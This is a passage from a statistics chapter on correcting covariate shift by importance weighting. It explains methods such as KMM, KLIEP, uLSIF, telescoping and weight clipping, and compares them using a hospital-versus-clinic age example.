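Bickel compared domain classifiers, KMM and separate density estimates on three tasks with naturally occurring shifts. In one task, spam filters were trained on 1,000 emails from various sources and tested on nine people's inboxes. Domain classifiers and KMM performed about equally well. The best result closed 30% of the gap between the unweighted filter and a perfect ranking of the emails, but that gap was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate density estimates did not beat unweighted training.

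When the training set was computer science papers from before 1996 and the test set was papers from after 1996, domain classifiers closed 15% of the gap, but KMM did far worse than no weighting. For landmine detection from nine radar features, KMM did better than the domain classifiers when the final model was logistic regression for all methods. Bickel tuned every method on labelled data from a similar shift, such as an additional inbox. Many analysts do not have such data. Without it, KMM would probably have done worse, since its kernel is harder to tune.

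In a simulation with partial overlap in *KMM-CP* (2026), classifier weights reduced the effective sample size, while KMM brought the averages of the two populations closer together. A variant of KMM that also discards target inputs without source support did well on both measures, but, like trimming, it gives no answer for the discarded inputs. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) calls KMM the most popular method for the problem and one of the few with guarantees that cover the whole procedure. It adds guarantees for logistic regression weights under specific assumptions about the model.

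A domain classifier is the better default. It handles large samples and mixtures of numbers, categories and text, and it can be tuned without target labels. It also gives weights for new records, which the analyst needs for validation. KMM suits smaller problems with few, continuous inputs, where the label varies smoothly with the inputs and the analyst knows what counts as similar. Its matrix K has n_S² entries, or 400 million for 20,000 source examples. KMM can also be used in validation, but the chapter's procedure solves a separate weighting problem for each training and validation part, or 21 problems for tenfold cross-validation.

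The analyst can quickly check the weights from either method by comparing the weighted source averages with the target averages, preferably on features that affect the label. For KMM, these should include features other than those it matched. A third approach, which includes KLIEP, fits w(x) directly as a function, so the analyst can evaluate it on held-out inputs without training a classifier.

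## Estimating the density ratio directly: KLIEP and least squares

An analyst can also fit w(x) directly as an unknown function, much as in ordinary regression. Nobody observes values of w(x), so the measure of fit must use only source and target inputs. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) use different measures.

Both usually model w(x) as a weighted sum of b nonnegative functions:

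ŵ(x) = α₁φ₁(x) + … + α_bφ_b(x)

Each φ is typically a Gaussian kernel centred on a target input, and the analyst estimates the coefficients α. The centres are target inputs because a function needs more kernels where its values are large, and the weights are largest where target inputs are common and source inputs are rare. In practice, 100 randomly chosen centres are usually enough.

### The KLIEP objective

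Multiplying the source density by the correct weights gives the target density. Any candidate ŵ therefore implies an estimate of the target, ŵ(x)S(x). Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, choose the candidate whose estimate is closest to T(x) in KL divergence:

KL = Σ T(x) · log [T(x) / (ŵ(x)S(x))] = Σ T(x) · log w(x) − Σ T(x) · log ŵ(x)

The first sum is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate has the largest second sum. The second sum is the average of log ŵ(x) over the target, which the analyst can estimate from target inputs alone.

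Multiplying every weight by a large number would raise this average without limit. KLIEP therefore requires the estimated weights to average 1 over the source, as the correct ones do. For source inputs xᵢ and target inputs zⱼ, the problem is

maximize Σⱼ log ŵ(zⱼ), subject to (1/n_S) · Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 and every α ≥ 0

In the age example, suppose each φ is 1 for patients in one age group and 0 for everyone else. KLIEP then maximizes 0.2 log α₁ + 0.3 log α₂ + 0.5 log α₃ subject to 0.8α₁ + 0.18α₂ + 0.02α₃ = 1. The maximum is 1.49, reached at the exact weights of 0.25, 1.67 and 25. Equal weights give 0, and the weights from KMM with a cap of 10 and an average of 1 give 1.26.

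### Fitting and tuning KLIEP

The problem is convex, so a simple iterative algorithm can find the best solution. The analyst starts with positive coefficients and repeats these steps until they stop changing:

1. Move the coefficients a small distance in the direction that raises the average log weight of the target inputs.
2. Shift them so that the weights average 1 over the source inputs.
3. Set any negative coefficients to zero.
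4. Rescale the coefficients so that the average is 1 again.

Many coefficients usually end up at zero, which makes the fitted function quick to evaluate.

The analyst still has to choose the kernel width, and for KLIEP can do so by cross-validation on the target inputs, without labels. The analyst splits the target inputs into, say, five parts, fits the weights to four parts and all the source inputs, and averages log ŵ(x) over the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the analyst chooses the width with the highest average across the five. Holding out no source inputs helps when labelled data are scarce and unlabelled target inputs are plentiful.

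In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) prove that the estimate converges to the best available one at a rate of about 1/√n with fixed functions φ, and slightly more slowly with kernels centred on target inputs. The proof assumes strict overlap, meaning that the true ratio has an upper bound and a positive lower bound.

The original algorithm goes through all the target inputs at every step. Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid this by modelling the logarithm of the weight as a sum of features, and dividing the weights by their source average so that they average 1. The algorithm then needs only the target average of each feature, which it computes once. Without regularization, the fitted weights make the weighted source average of each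 feature equal its target average. If the features are indicators for age group and sex, this is the same as raking.

### The KLIEP experiments

Sugiyama and colleagues first tested KLIEP on simulated normal data with 1 to 20 inputs, where the true weights are known. The error of separate density estimates rose sharply with the number of inputs, while KLIEP, KMM and logistic regression with suitable kernel widths had smaller errors.

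They then used nine standard regression and classification data sets, with 100 labelled source examples and 500 target inputs in each trial. A random selection rule made small values of one input rarer in the target than in the source. The table gives the average prediction error over the nine data sets, where 1 is the error without weights:

| Source of the weights | Average error |
|---|---|
| KLIEP, width chosen by cross-validation | 0.94 |
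| KMM, width 0.01 | 1.00 |
| KMM, width 0.3 | 0.98 |
| KMM, width 1 | 1.20 |
| Logistic regression, width chosen by cross-validation | 1.06 |
| Separate density estimates | 1.07 |

KLIEP had a lower error than no weighting on all nine data sets, but the reductions were modest, from 1 to 14%, and individual trials varied much more than this. Weighting by separate density estimates did worse than no weighting on seven of the nine. The KMM rows show how much an untuned kernel width matters.

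The comparison with logistic regression is less reliable because the simulations used it without regularization, as Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) point out in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*. When they repeated the simulations with regularization, logistic regression's results improved, and they call it the most accurate existing method.

### Least-squares fitting

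Kanamori and colleagues measure fit by the squared error of the weights, averaged over the source. Expanding the square gives

½ Σ S(x) · (ŵ(x) − w(x))² = ½ Σ S(x) · ŵ(x)² − Σ S(x) · w(x) · ŵ(x) + a constant

The middle term seems to require the unknown w(x). But S(x) · w(x) = T(x), so that term is just the target average of ŵ(x). The analyst can therefore minimize

J = ½ · (source average of ŵ(x)²) − (target average of ŵ(x))

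without knowing a single true weight. Substituting the sum of kernels turns this into ½ αᵀHα − hᵀα. Here H is a matrix whose entries are the source averages of the products φₖ(x)φₗ(x), and h is a vector of the target averages of each φₗ(x).

LSIF minimizes this expression with nonnegative coefficients and a penalty on their sum. Kanamori and colleagues devised a fast way to compute the solutions for all penalty strengths at once, but found that rounding errors build up and make it unreliable. They recommend unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF), which drops the requirement that coefficients be nonnegative and adds the penalty (λ/2) · αᵀα instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hα + λα = h, and therefore

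α = (H + λI)⁻¹h

where I is the identity matrix. The analyst then replaces any negative coefficients with zero. With 100 kernels, this means solving 100 linear equations, however many inputs there are.

With one indicator per age group, the formula becomes the target share divided by the source share plus λ:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, under 40 | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.222 |
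| Weight, 40 to 64 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| Weight, 65 or over | 25 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Average weight | 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| J (lower is better) | −6.5 | −5.8 | −2.2 |
| Estimated hospital error rate | 19% | 17% | 11.7% |

uLSIF does not force the weights to average 1, so the error rates use weights rescaled to do so. With λ = 0.01, the weight falls by 1% in the youngest group but by a third in the oldest, because λ is half of the oldest group's source share. Regularization therefore pulls the estimate towards the clinic's own error rate of 6.4%.

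The table uses exact shares, so λ = 0 is best. In a small sample, some regularization can help. If a sample of 100 clinic patients contained one person aged 65 or over instead of two, the unregularized weight would double from 25 to 50. With λ = 0.01, the weight would rise from 16.7 to 25.

The analyst chooses λ and the kernel width by computing J on held-out source and target inputs. For uLSIF, a matrix identity gives the leave-one-out score, which holds out each input in turn, with about as much computation as a single fit. In the simulations, uLSIF was about as accurate as regularized logistic regression and about five times faster when both methods searched 81 combinations of settings.

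*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls the method one of the most standard ways to estimate a density ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) keeps the squared-error objective but replaces the sum of kernels with a neural network, and adds constraints on calibration and on the second moment of the weights. uLSIF is a good first choice for data with a few continuous inputs because it is fast and easy to tune, but a domain classifier is the better default for text or mixed data.

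### How the methods are related

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori show that logistic regression, KMM, KLIEP and LSIF are all special cases of one framework, based on the Bregman divergence. For a convex function f, this divergence is the source average of

f(w(x)) − f(ŵ(x)) − f′(ŵ(x)) · (w(x) − ŵ(x))

This is the gap at w(x) between f and its tangent line at ŵ(x), so it is zero when the estimate is exact and positive otherwise. As with least squares, each term containing the unknown w(x) is either constant or equal to a target average.

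The choice f(t) = t²/2 gives LSIF, and f(t) = t log t − t gives the KLIEP objective. With samples of equal size, f(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) gives logistic regression. If the model can represent the true ratio, all three approach the same answer as the samples grow. If it can't, they make different compromises. Suppose that every weight in the age example is wrong by the same small percentage. The loss then divides between the groups as follows:

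| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.8% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| KLIEP | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Least squares | 0.4% | 3.8% | 95.8% |

Least squares mainly fits the largest weights, which affect the weighted average most but are estimated from the fewest source examples. KLIEP spreads its loss across inputs in proportion to their share of the target population. Logistic regression mainly fits inputs that are common in both populations, so it can fit well overall while getting the largest weights badly wrong. An analyst who uses a simple domain classifier such as logistic regression should therefore check its largest weights separately.

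### The relative density ratio

The relative density ratio avoids the small denominators behind the largest weights by comparing the target with a mixture of target and source. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Yamada and colleagues. If the target makes up a share γ of the mixture, the relative ratio is

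T(x) / (γT(x) + (1 − γ)S(x)) = w(x) / (γw(x) + 1 − γ)

which never exceeds 1/γ. Relative uLSIF (RuLSIF) estimates it with the uLSIF formula, except that the averages in H are over the mixture instead of the source. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, regularization lowers the oldest group's relative weight by only 4%, compared with a third for the ordinary weight, because this group makes up 26% of the mixture.

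However, the relative ratio does not fully correct the shift:

| γ | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 or over | Estimated hospital error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 25 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.56 | 7.4 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 8.6% |

The last column again uses weights rescaled to average 1. Relative weights are more stable, but they introduce this bias. With γ = 0.5, the relative ratio is twice the probability that a point with given covariates comes from the target when source and target samples are pooled in equal numbers, so RuLSIF amounts to a domain classifier fitted by least squares.

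### When source and target lie far apart

Direct methods cannot estimate weights for inputs that the source lacks. If the clinic saw nobody aged 65 or over, uLSIF would give that group a weight of 0.5/λ, which depends on the penalty λ and not on how rare such patients are. The weight would be 50 for λ = 0.01 and 500 for λ = 0.001. KLIEP would give no finite weight, because its constraint involves only source inputs and so would not limit the weight for this group.

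Estimates can also fail when the source technically covers the target. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. A classifier that separates two very different samples gets almost every case right even if its odds are far from correct. Suppose the true odds that certain records came from the target are a million to one, and a classifier puts them at 10,000 to one. The weights are 100 times too small, but the total logistic loss over 10,000 such records rises by only about 1, which is too little to reveal the error reliably.

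Rhodes and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two normal distributions that have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. Their model has one parameter and contains the true ratio, but the estimate from 10,000 samples is still far off. Multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduces the error by a constant amount. They find that classifiers typically fail once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. Estimates can also fail below that level, as in their own example, where the divergence of the narrow distribution from the wide one is about 13 nats. In the age example, the divergence is 1.49 nats.

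Their remedy, telescoping, is to estimate a chain of easier ratios and multiply them:

T(x)/S(x) = T(x)/p₁(x) · p₁(x)/p₂(x) · … · p_k(x)/S(x)

The analyst creates the intermediate distributions p₁ to p_k by pairing target inputs with source inputs at random and combining each pair, with gradually more weight on the source input. For discrete data, the analyst instead takes some variables from one member of the pair and the rest from the other. A separate classifier then estimates the ratio between each distribution and the next, and the classifiers usually share most of their network. If source and target are normal with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 7, the divergence between them is 24.5 nats. Six intermediate distributions with means from 1 to 6 replace this with seven steps of 0.5 nats each.

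In the earlier example, telescoping recovers the correct ratio almost exactly with three intermediate distributions and the same 10,000 samples. The method needs neighbouring distributions to be close enough to estimate each ratio well. It also needs each classifier to be accurate on inputs unlike its training data, because the final estimate is the product of all the ratios at the same x. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in their experiments but think it needs more analysis.

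For covariate shift, telescoping improves the estimate of the ratio but does not improve overlap. The second moment of the weights is at least e raised to the KL divergence. At a divergence of 20 nats, that is at least 485 million, so a weighted average over any ordinary sample would be very noisy even with exact weights. Rhodes and colleagues apply the method mainly to problems that need the ratio itself, such as measuring how strongly two variables depend on each other. An analyst who needs telescoping to estimate the weights should first check whether weighted training can work.

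### Estimating the ratio in a learned representation

Source and target often differ in ways unrelated to the label. Suppose that 90% of the hospital's patients but only 10% of the clinic's live in the north of the city, and that address is unrelated to age or disease. Including address multiplies the weight of northern patients by 9 and divides that of southern patients by 9. The oldest northern patients have a weight of 225, and the second moment of the weights rises from 13 to 106, although address does not improve the predictions.

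In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) remove such differences in three stages. They first use labelled source data to learn a representation R(x), a short list of features that predict the label. They then train a domain classifier on R(x) to estimate the weights, and use those weights to fit the prediction model to R(x). The correct weight for a value of R(x) is the average of the original weights over source inputs with that value. If R(x) keeps only age, the oldest group's weight is 0.1 × 225 + 0.9 × 2.78 = 25 again.

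The representation has to discard information to have this effect. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that a one-to-one transformation of the inputs leaves the density ratio unchanged.

The central assumption of Jiao and colleagues is that, once R(x) is known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label. They also assume covariate shift, upper and lower bounds on w(x), and smooth functions. Their error bound then depends on the number of features in R(x) rather than the number of original inputs. With their smoothness index set to 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data for 5 features and 134 million times as much for 50 inputs. These are worst-case guarantees, so the gain in practice may be much smaller. In their experiments on six synthetic and real data sets, the method had higher average accuracy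 than versions without the representation, without weights, or with weights estimated from the original inputs.

If the representation drops relevant information, covariate shift can fail for R(x) even though it holds for x. For example, merging smokers with non-smokers would have the same effect as omitting smoking from the records. The analyst can test for this using only source labels, by checking whether adding the original inputs improves predictions based on R(x). The check works only where the source covers the target, so it would miss the problem in Johansson and colleagues' example with two measurements.

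### Ratios with no upper bound

Many convergence proofs assume that w(x) has an upper bound, which fails even for two normal distributions with different means and the same standard deviation. Liu and colleagues give a method for this case that needs no parametric model of the ratio. They estimate the relative ratio, which is always bounded, cap it just below 1/γ, and convert it back to an ordinary weight:

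w(x) = (1 − γ)r(x) / (1 − γr(x))

where r(x) is the relative ratio. The cap is necessary because the conversion greatly magnifies errors in large weights. With γ = 0.5, the oldest group's relative ratio is 1.923. An estimate 1% too high gives a weight of 34 instead of 25, and one 1% too low gives 20. An estimate of 2 would give an infinite weight. The cap corresponds to a maximum weight that rises with the sample size, so the bias it causes shrinks as data accumulate.

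The theory assumes that the relative ratio is smooth enough for the chosen kernel and that the source average of w(x)ᵐ is finite for some m above 2. If ι measures the smoothness, with a minimum of ½, the bound on the root-mean-square error of the weights shrinks with the number n of unlabelled inputs from each population roughly as n⁻ᵏ, where

k = ι/(2ι + 1) · (1 − 4/m)

The bound therefore shrinks only if m is above 4, a stricter condition than the one the theorem states. A normal source with standard deviation 1 and a normal target with the same mean and standard deviation 1.2 do not meet the stricter condition, although their weights have a finite second moment.

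Estimating the weights can also take far more data than fitting the predictions. When all moments are finite, Liu and colleagues obtain nearly the best possible convergence rate for the predictions if the number of unlabelled inputs grows at least as fast as the number of labelled examples raised to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). Ignoring constants, for 1,000 labelled examples that means about 32,000 unlabelled inputs from each population when ι = 1, and a million when ι = ½.

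Other recent methods make different assumptions instead. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that uses a neural network and the LSIF objective to fit a capped ratio, which must be smooth. A 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues estimates the logarithm of the ratio, and its theory requires the ratio to stay above some positive number. That condition fails if the source contains a group that never occurs in the target, although such a group does not harm weighting itself.

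## Measuring and limiting the variance of the weights

Even exact weights make an estimate noisier, because a few source examples with large weights can dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. An analyst can reduce the loss by making the weights more equal, but then the weighted source no longer matches the target.

### Effective sample size

The weighted average loss is Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ. If the losses are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of this average for given weights is σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². An unweighted average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

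m = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This m is the effective sample size, and survey statisticians credit its formula to Leslie Kish. The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one example has nearly all the weight.

Correct weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample m is close to n divided by the mean squared weight. In the age example the mean squared weight is 13.05, so m is about 77 for 1,000 clinic patients.

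Kish's formula uses only the weights, but the precision of the estimate also depends on the losses. The model's errors vary most among the oldest patients, who also have the largest weights. As a result, 1,000 clinic patients estimate the hospital's error rate with a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, while 77 hospital patients would give a standard error of 4.5 points. For a particular loss, the analyst can estimate the standard error directly as √(Σ wᵢ²(Lᵢ − R̂)²) / Σ wᵢ, where R̂ is the weighted average loss.

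### How fast the cost rises

Suppose that source inputs are normal with mean 0, target inputs are normal with mean μ, and both have standard deviation 1. Dividing the target density by the source density gives the weight w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2). The squared weight is exp(2μx − μ²), and the source average of exp(2μx) is exp(2μ²), so the mean squared weight is exp(μ²).

| Distance between means | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
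|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 779 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 2 | 55 | 18 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.1 |

If the inputs are independent within each population, the weight is a product of one factor per input, and the mean squared weight is the product of the factors' mean squares. With ten inputs whose means each differ by 0.5 between the populations, the mean squared weight is 12, which leaves an effective size of 82 out of 1,000. With twenty such inputs, the effective size is 7.

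Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that adding an input can never raise the large-sample effective size, whether or not the inputs are independent. The weight based on a few inputs is the average of the full weights over source cases that share those inputs. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so using fewer inputs never raises the mean squared weight. Including the irrelevant address in the earlier example would cut the effective size from 77 to 9. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting features before weighting, which is safe only if the discarded inputs carry no further information about the label.

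A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. If source and target are normal with the same mean and the source has standard deviation 1, the mean squared weight is 1.1 when the target standard deviation is 1.2 and 3.6 when it is 1.4. The mean squared weight becomes infinite when the target standard deviation reaches √2 (about 1.414). For normal distributions, it is finite only if the source variance is more than half the target variance.

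### Two ways for weighting to fail

In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) set out to explain why weighting sometimes fails in practice even when the weights are known. In one of their examples, the source and target distributions are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. Although every source point is also a plausible target point, a sample of 10,000 source points typically reaches only about 4.3 units from the centre, and two thirds of target inputs lie further out. The few most extreme source points get very large weights and largely determine which model is selected.

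In another example, the two distributions have equal standard deviations, but their means are 7 standard deviations apart. With 10,000 source points, the weights usually average less than 0.01 instead of 1, so the weighted error rate is below 1% both for a classifier and for one that always predicts the opposite label. Dividing by the total weight corrects the scale, but the result may then depend almost entirely on a single source point.

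They also ran a simulation in two dimensions. Source and target each consisted of two round normal clusters, one at the origin and the other 2 units to the right in the source and 2 units up in the target. Labels were positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the models were straight lines touching that circle. When the source clusters had 0.75 times the target's standard deviation, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied greatly between runs. The mean squared weight is finite only when this ratio is above 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it was finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

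### The Rényi divergence and error bounds

The Rényi divergence of order α measures how far the target is from the source:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ T(x) · w(x)^(α − 1)

At order 2, the sum is the average weight over the target, which equals the mean squared weight over the source because T(x) · w(x) = S(x) · w(x)². The effective sample size is therefore about n · exp(−D₂). In the age example, D₂ is log 13.05 = 2.57 nats. As the order approaches 1, the divergence approaches the KL divergence (1.49 nats here), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest weight (3.22 nats).

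Cortes and colleagues use these quantities to bound the error of the weighted average for losses between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then for one model fixed in advance the estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

M · √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the target risk. With M = 25, n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this is 107 percentage points, which is useless. A sharper bound uses the mean squared weight, written d₂. With the same probability, the target risk exceeds the estimate by at most

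2M · log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2d₂ · log(1/δ) / n)

In the example this is 33 points, or 9 points with 10,000 patients. The largest weight now appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n. Some dependence on d₂ is unavoidable, because the weighted loss of a model that is always wrong is the average weight, whose standard deviation is √((d₂ − 1)/n).

A bound that applies only when the weights have a maximum excludes many harmless cases. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post, points out that normal distributions with means of 0 and 0.05 are nearly identical but still have unbounded weights. The huge weights occur only at inputs that are extremely unlikely in both populations, and the mean squared weight is just 1.0025.

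For such cases Cortes and colleagues need only a finite d₂. Their bound on the gap between estimate and target risk is

2^(5/4) · √d₂ · [(p · log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

where e is the base of natural logarithms and p is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. The bound holds for all models in the class at once, so it also covers the one that training selects. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times for a bound that shrinks as 1/√n. The blog post traces the power 3/8 to a step in the proof that replaces an awkward logarithmic expression with a simple power. Keeping the original expression brings the rate back to 1/√n apart from a logarithmic factor, so the slower rate is mostly the price of a readable formula.

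### Self-normalization

The mildest way to stabilize the estimate is self-normalization, which divides by the total weight instead of by n. If a model is wrong about everyone, the self-normalized estimate of its error rate is always 100%, while the plain estimate varies with the average weight. In the age example, self-normalization lowers the standard error from 6.1 to 5.3 points and, with 1,000 patients, introduces a bias of only about −0.1 points.

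Self-normalization can also add noise. If a model were wrong about 30% of patients under 40 and nobody else, its hospital error rate would be 6%. The plain estimate would have a standard error of 0.3 points and the self-normalized one 0.8, because self-normalization divides by the total weight, which depends partly on older patients, for whom the model makes no errors. In training, dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of models unless the objective includes a regularization penalty.

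Self-normalization does not solve the problem of rare, very large weights. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) studies this problem in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how another rule would have performed. It shows that for some distributions, with either plain or self-normalized weights, the error that is exceeded with probability δ is of order √(d₂/(δn)). The best achievable order is √(d₂ · log(1/δ)/n). Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the first expression by about 7 and the second by about 1.5.

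### Clipping and grouping

Clipping replaces w(x) with min(w(x), M), so no example counts more than M times. Before rescaling, clipping can only lower the estimate, and the resulting bias is at most d₂/M for losses between 0 and 1. Metelli and colleagues balance this bias against the variance with a threshold M of order √(n · d₂ / log(1/δ)). For δ = 5% and ignoring constants, the threshold in the age example is 21 with 100 patients and 66 with 1,000. The largest weight is 25, so clipping changes no weights in the larger sample. If M instead stays fixed as the sample grows, any bias from clipping remains.

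In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping did not change performance until they capped the largest 1% of weights, which made it worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they result from estimation errors.

Their own alternative sorts source examples by weight, divides them into groups of equal size, and gives each example its group's average weight. Unlike clipping, this keeps the total weight the same. Using a single group is equivalent to unweighted training, and using one example per group is equivalent to full weighting. They chose the number of groups by tenfold cross-validation, and training converged faster than with the original weights.

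### Flattening with an exponent

Shimodaira's method raises each weight to a power λ between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (full weighting). For the two normal distributions with equal spread, w(x)^λ is proportional to exp(λμx), so weighting the source by it gives a normal distribution with mean λμ. An exponent of 0.5 therefore fits the model to a population halfway between source and target. For μ = 2, this raises the effective size from 18 under full weighting to 368, out of 1,000.

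As with full weighting, the exponent λ changes the large-sample fit only if the model is misspecified. In that case, an exponent below 1 generally gives the best-fitting line for a population other than the target. Zhang and colleagues show that the variance of weighted least squares depends on averages of w(x)^(2λ) over the source distribution, so large weights matter more as λ rises.

The next table shows the error rates in the age example under several stabilizers, computed after rescaling each set of weights to average 1. The second model is the earlier candidate with error rates of 8, 10 and 20% in the three groups. The first row shows the true hospital error rates.

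| Method | Weights before rescaling, youngest to oldest | Effective size of 1,000 | First model's error | Second model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.25, 1.67, 25 | 77 | 19% | 14.6% |
| Clipping at 10 | 0.25, 1.67, 10 | 192 | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| One weight for everyone aged 40 or over | 0.25, 4, 4 | 308 | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Exponent 0.5 | 0.5, 1.29, 5 | 536 | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| No weights | 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 6.4% | 8.6% |

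An exponent of 0.5 makes the effective sample size seven times as large but leads to the wrong choice of model. The second model, which is the right choice, has the lower estimated error rate for any exponent above about 0.54 and for any clipping threshold above 3. A stabilizer can therefore bias the estimated error rate badly and still lead to the right choice.

The acceptable amount of bias depends on the sample size. Clipping the weights at 10 lowers the standard error of the first model's estimated error rate from 5.3 to 3.3 points with 1,000 patients, but adds a bias of 4.7 points. Clipping gives a lower mean squared error than the original weights only with fewer than about 800 patients. Shimodaira's information criterion and weighted cross-validation are the usual ways to choose an exponent for the weights.

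### Smoother corrections

Metelli and colleagues place several of these methods in one family. Each takes a power mean of the weight and the number 1:

((1 − c) · w(x)^s + c)^(1/s)

Here c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction and s sets its shape. As s approaches 0, the formula becomes w(x)^(1 − c), which is exponent flattening. As s goes to minus infinity, it becomes clipping at 1. They concentrate on s = −1, which gives

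w(x) / (1 − c + c · w(x))

This is the relative density ratio that RuLSIF estimates, with c in place of γ. For losses between 0 and 1, the bias is at most c · d₂, and the recommended setting is c = √(2 · log(1/δ) / (d₂ · n)). With a large enough sample, the resulting error bound has the best achievable order.

For 1,000 clinic patients and δ = 5%, c is 0.021. The oldest group's weight falls from 25 to 16.5, while the other two groups' weights hardly change. The effective sample size rises from 77 to 115, and the estimated error rate after rescaling is 16.7%. This method reduces the largest weight less than clipping at 10 does, and its effect shrinks as the sample grows.

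The formula for c depends on d₂, but the average squared weight in a sample is a poor estimate of d₂ when the weights have a heavy tail. Metelli and colleagues therefore estimate d₂ from the corrected weights. Because those weights depend on c, they look for a value of c that satisfies the formula with the resulting estimate. Their guarantee for this version requires larger samples and a finite average of w(x)³.

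One test compared four ways to estimate the mean of 100 · cos(2πx) for a normal target with mean 0.5 and variance 1.9, using samples from a standard normal source. The mean squared weight was 27.9. With 1,000 samples, the average absolute error was 5.8 for plain weights, 5.1 for self-normalized weights, 4.2 for clipping and 2.1 for the new correction with c chosen from the data.

This test makes strong corrections look better than they are. The cosine oscillates so quickly that its mean is almost zero under both distributions, so shrinking the weights causes no noticeable bias. An unweighted average would have an error of about 1.8, lower than that of any weighted method. In tests on 11 classification data sets recast as decision problems, the correction with c set by the formula did about as well as self-normalization.

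The new correction also changes smoothly with w(x), whereas clipping has a corner at the threshold. Smoothness helps when a learner adjusts the target decision rule, because the weights then change during training. Under covariate shift the weights stay fixed while the model trains, so smoothness offers little advantage.

### Averaging models over exponents

Instead of choosing one exponent, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model for each of 11 exponents from 0 to 1 and average the models. To choose each model's share, they minimize

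(average squared difference from the fully weighted model's predictions) + φ · (average covariance with those predictions)

where both averages are over target inputs and the covariance comes from noise in the labels. The fully weighted model serves as a noisy but nearly unbiased stand-in for the best line. Because the same noisy labels affect both sets of predictions, the averaged model looks closer to this stand-in than it should. Setting φ = 2 removes that effect, so the criterion estimates the averaged model's target error up to a constant.

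For misspecified models, the method provably does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the candidates. For well-specified models, the shares concentrate on exponents near 0 if φ grows with the sample size, for example as log n. The proofs assume that the true weights are bounded above and that the errors in the estimated weights become small.

They tested the method on US birth records, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. A linear model predicted birth weight from facts about the mother, the pregnancy and the baby. The table gives each method's average excess over the lowest squared error in each trial, in units of 0.01 kg²:

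| Labelled source records | Averaging, φ = log n | Exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation | No weights | Full weights | Clipping at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Averaging did best at every sample size, but the gains were small. With 200 records, it reduced the squared error by (19 grams)² compared with no weighting. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping the weights barely improved it. In simulations with a misspecified model, no weighting was especially competitive when the sample was small and the labels were noisy, and stronger weighting helped more as the noise fell. The evidence so far covers only linear models with squared error.

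### Reading the diagnostics

The analyst should compute the effective sample size from the weights before any clipping or flattening. Clipping and flattening always raise the effective sample size, so a high value computed afterward is no evidence of a good correction. Setting every weight to 1, for example, gives the full n but removes the correction entirely. The effective sample size needed depends on the task. A value of 77 is enough to estimate an error rate roughly, but too small to fit a model with 50 coefficients reliably.

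It also helps to look at how the total weight is distributed across records. In the age example, 20 records carry half the weight, so the analyst could check them by hand for errors.

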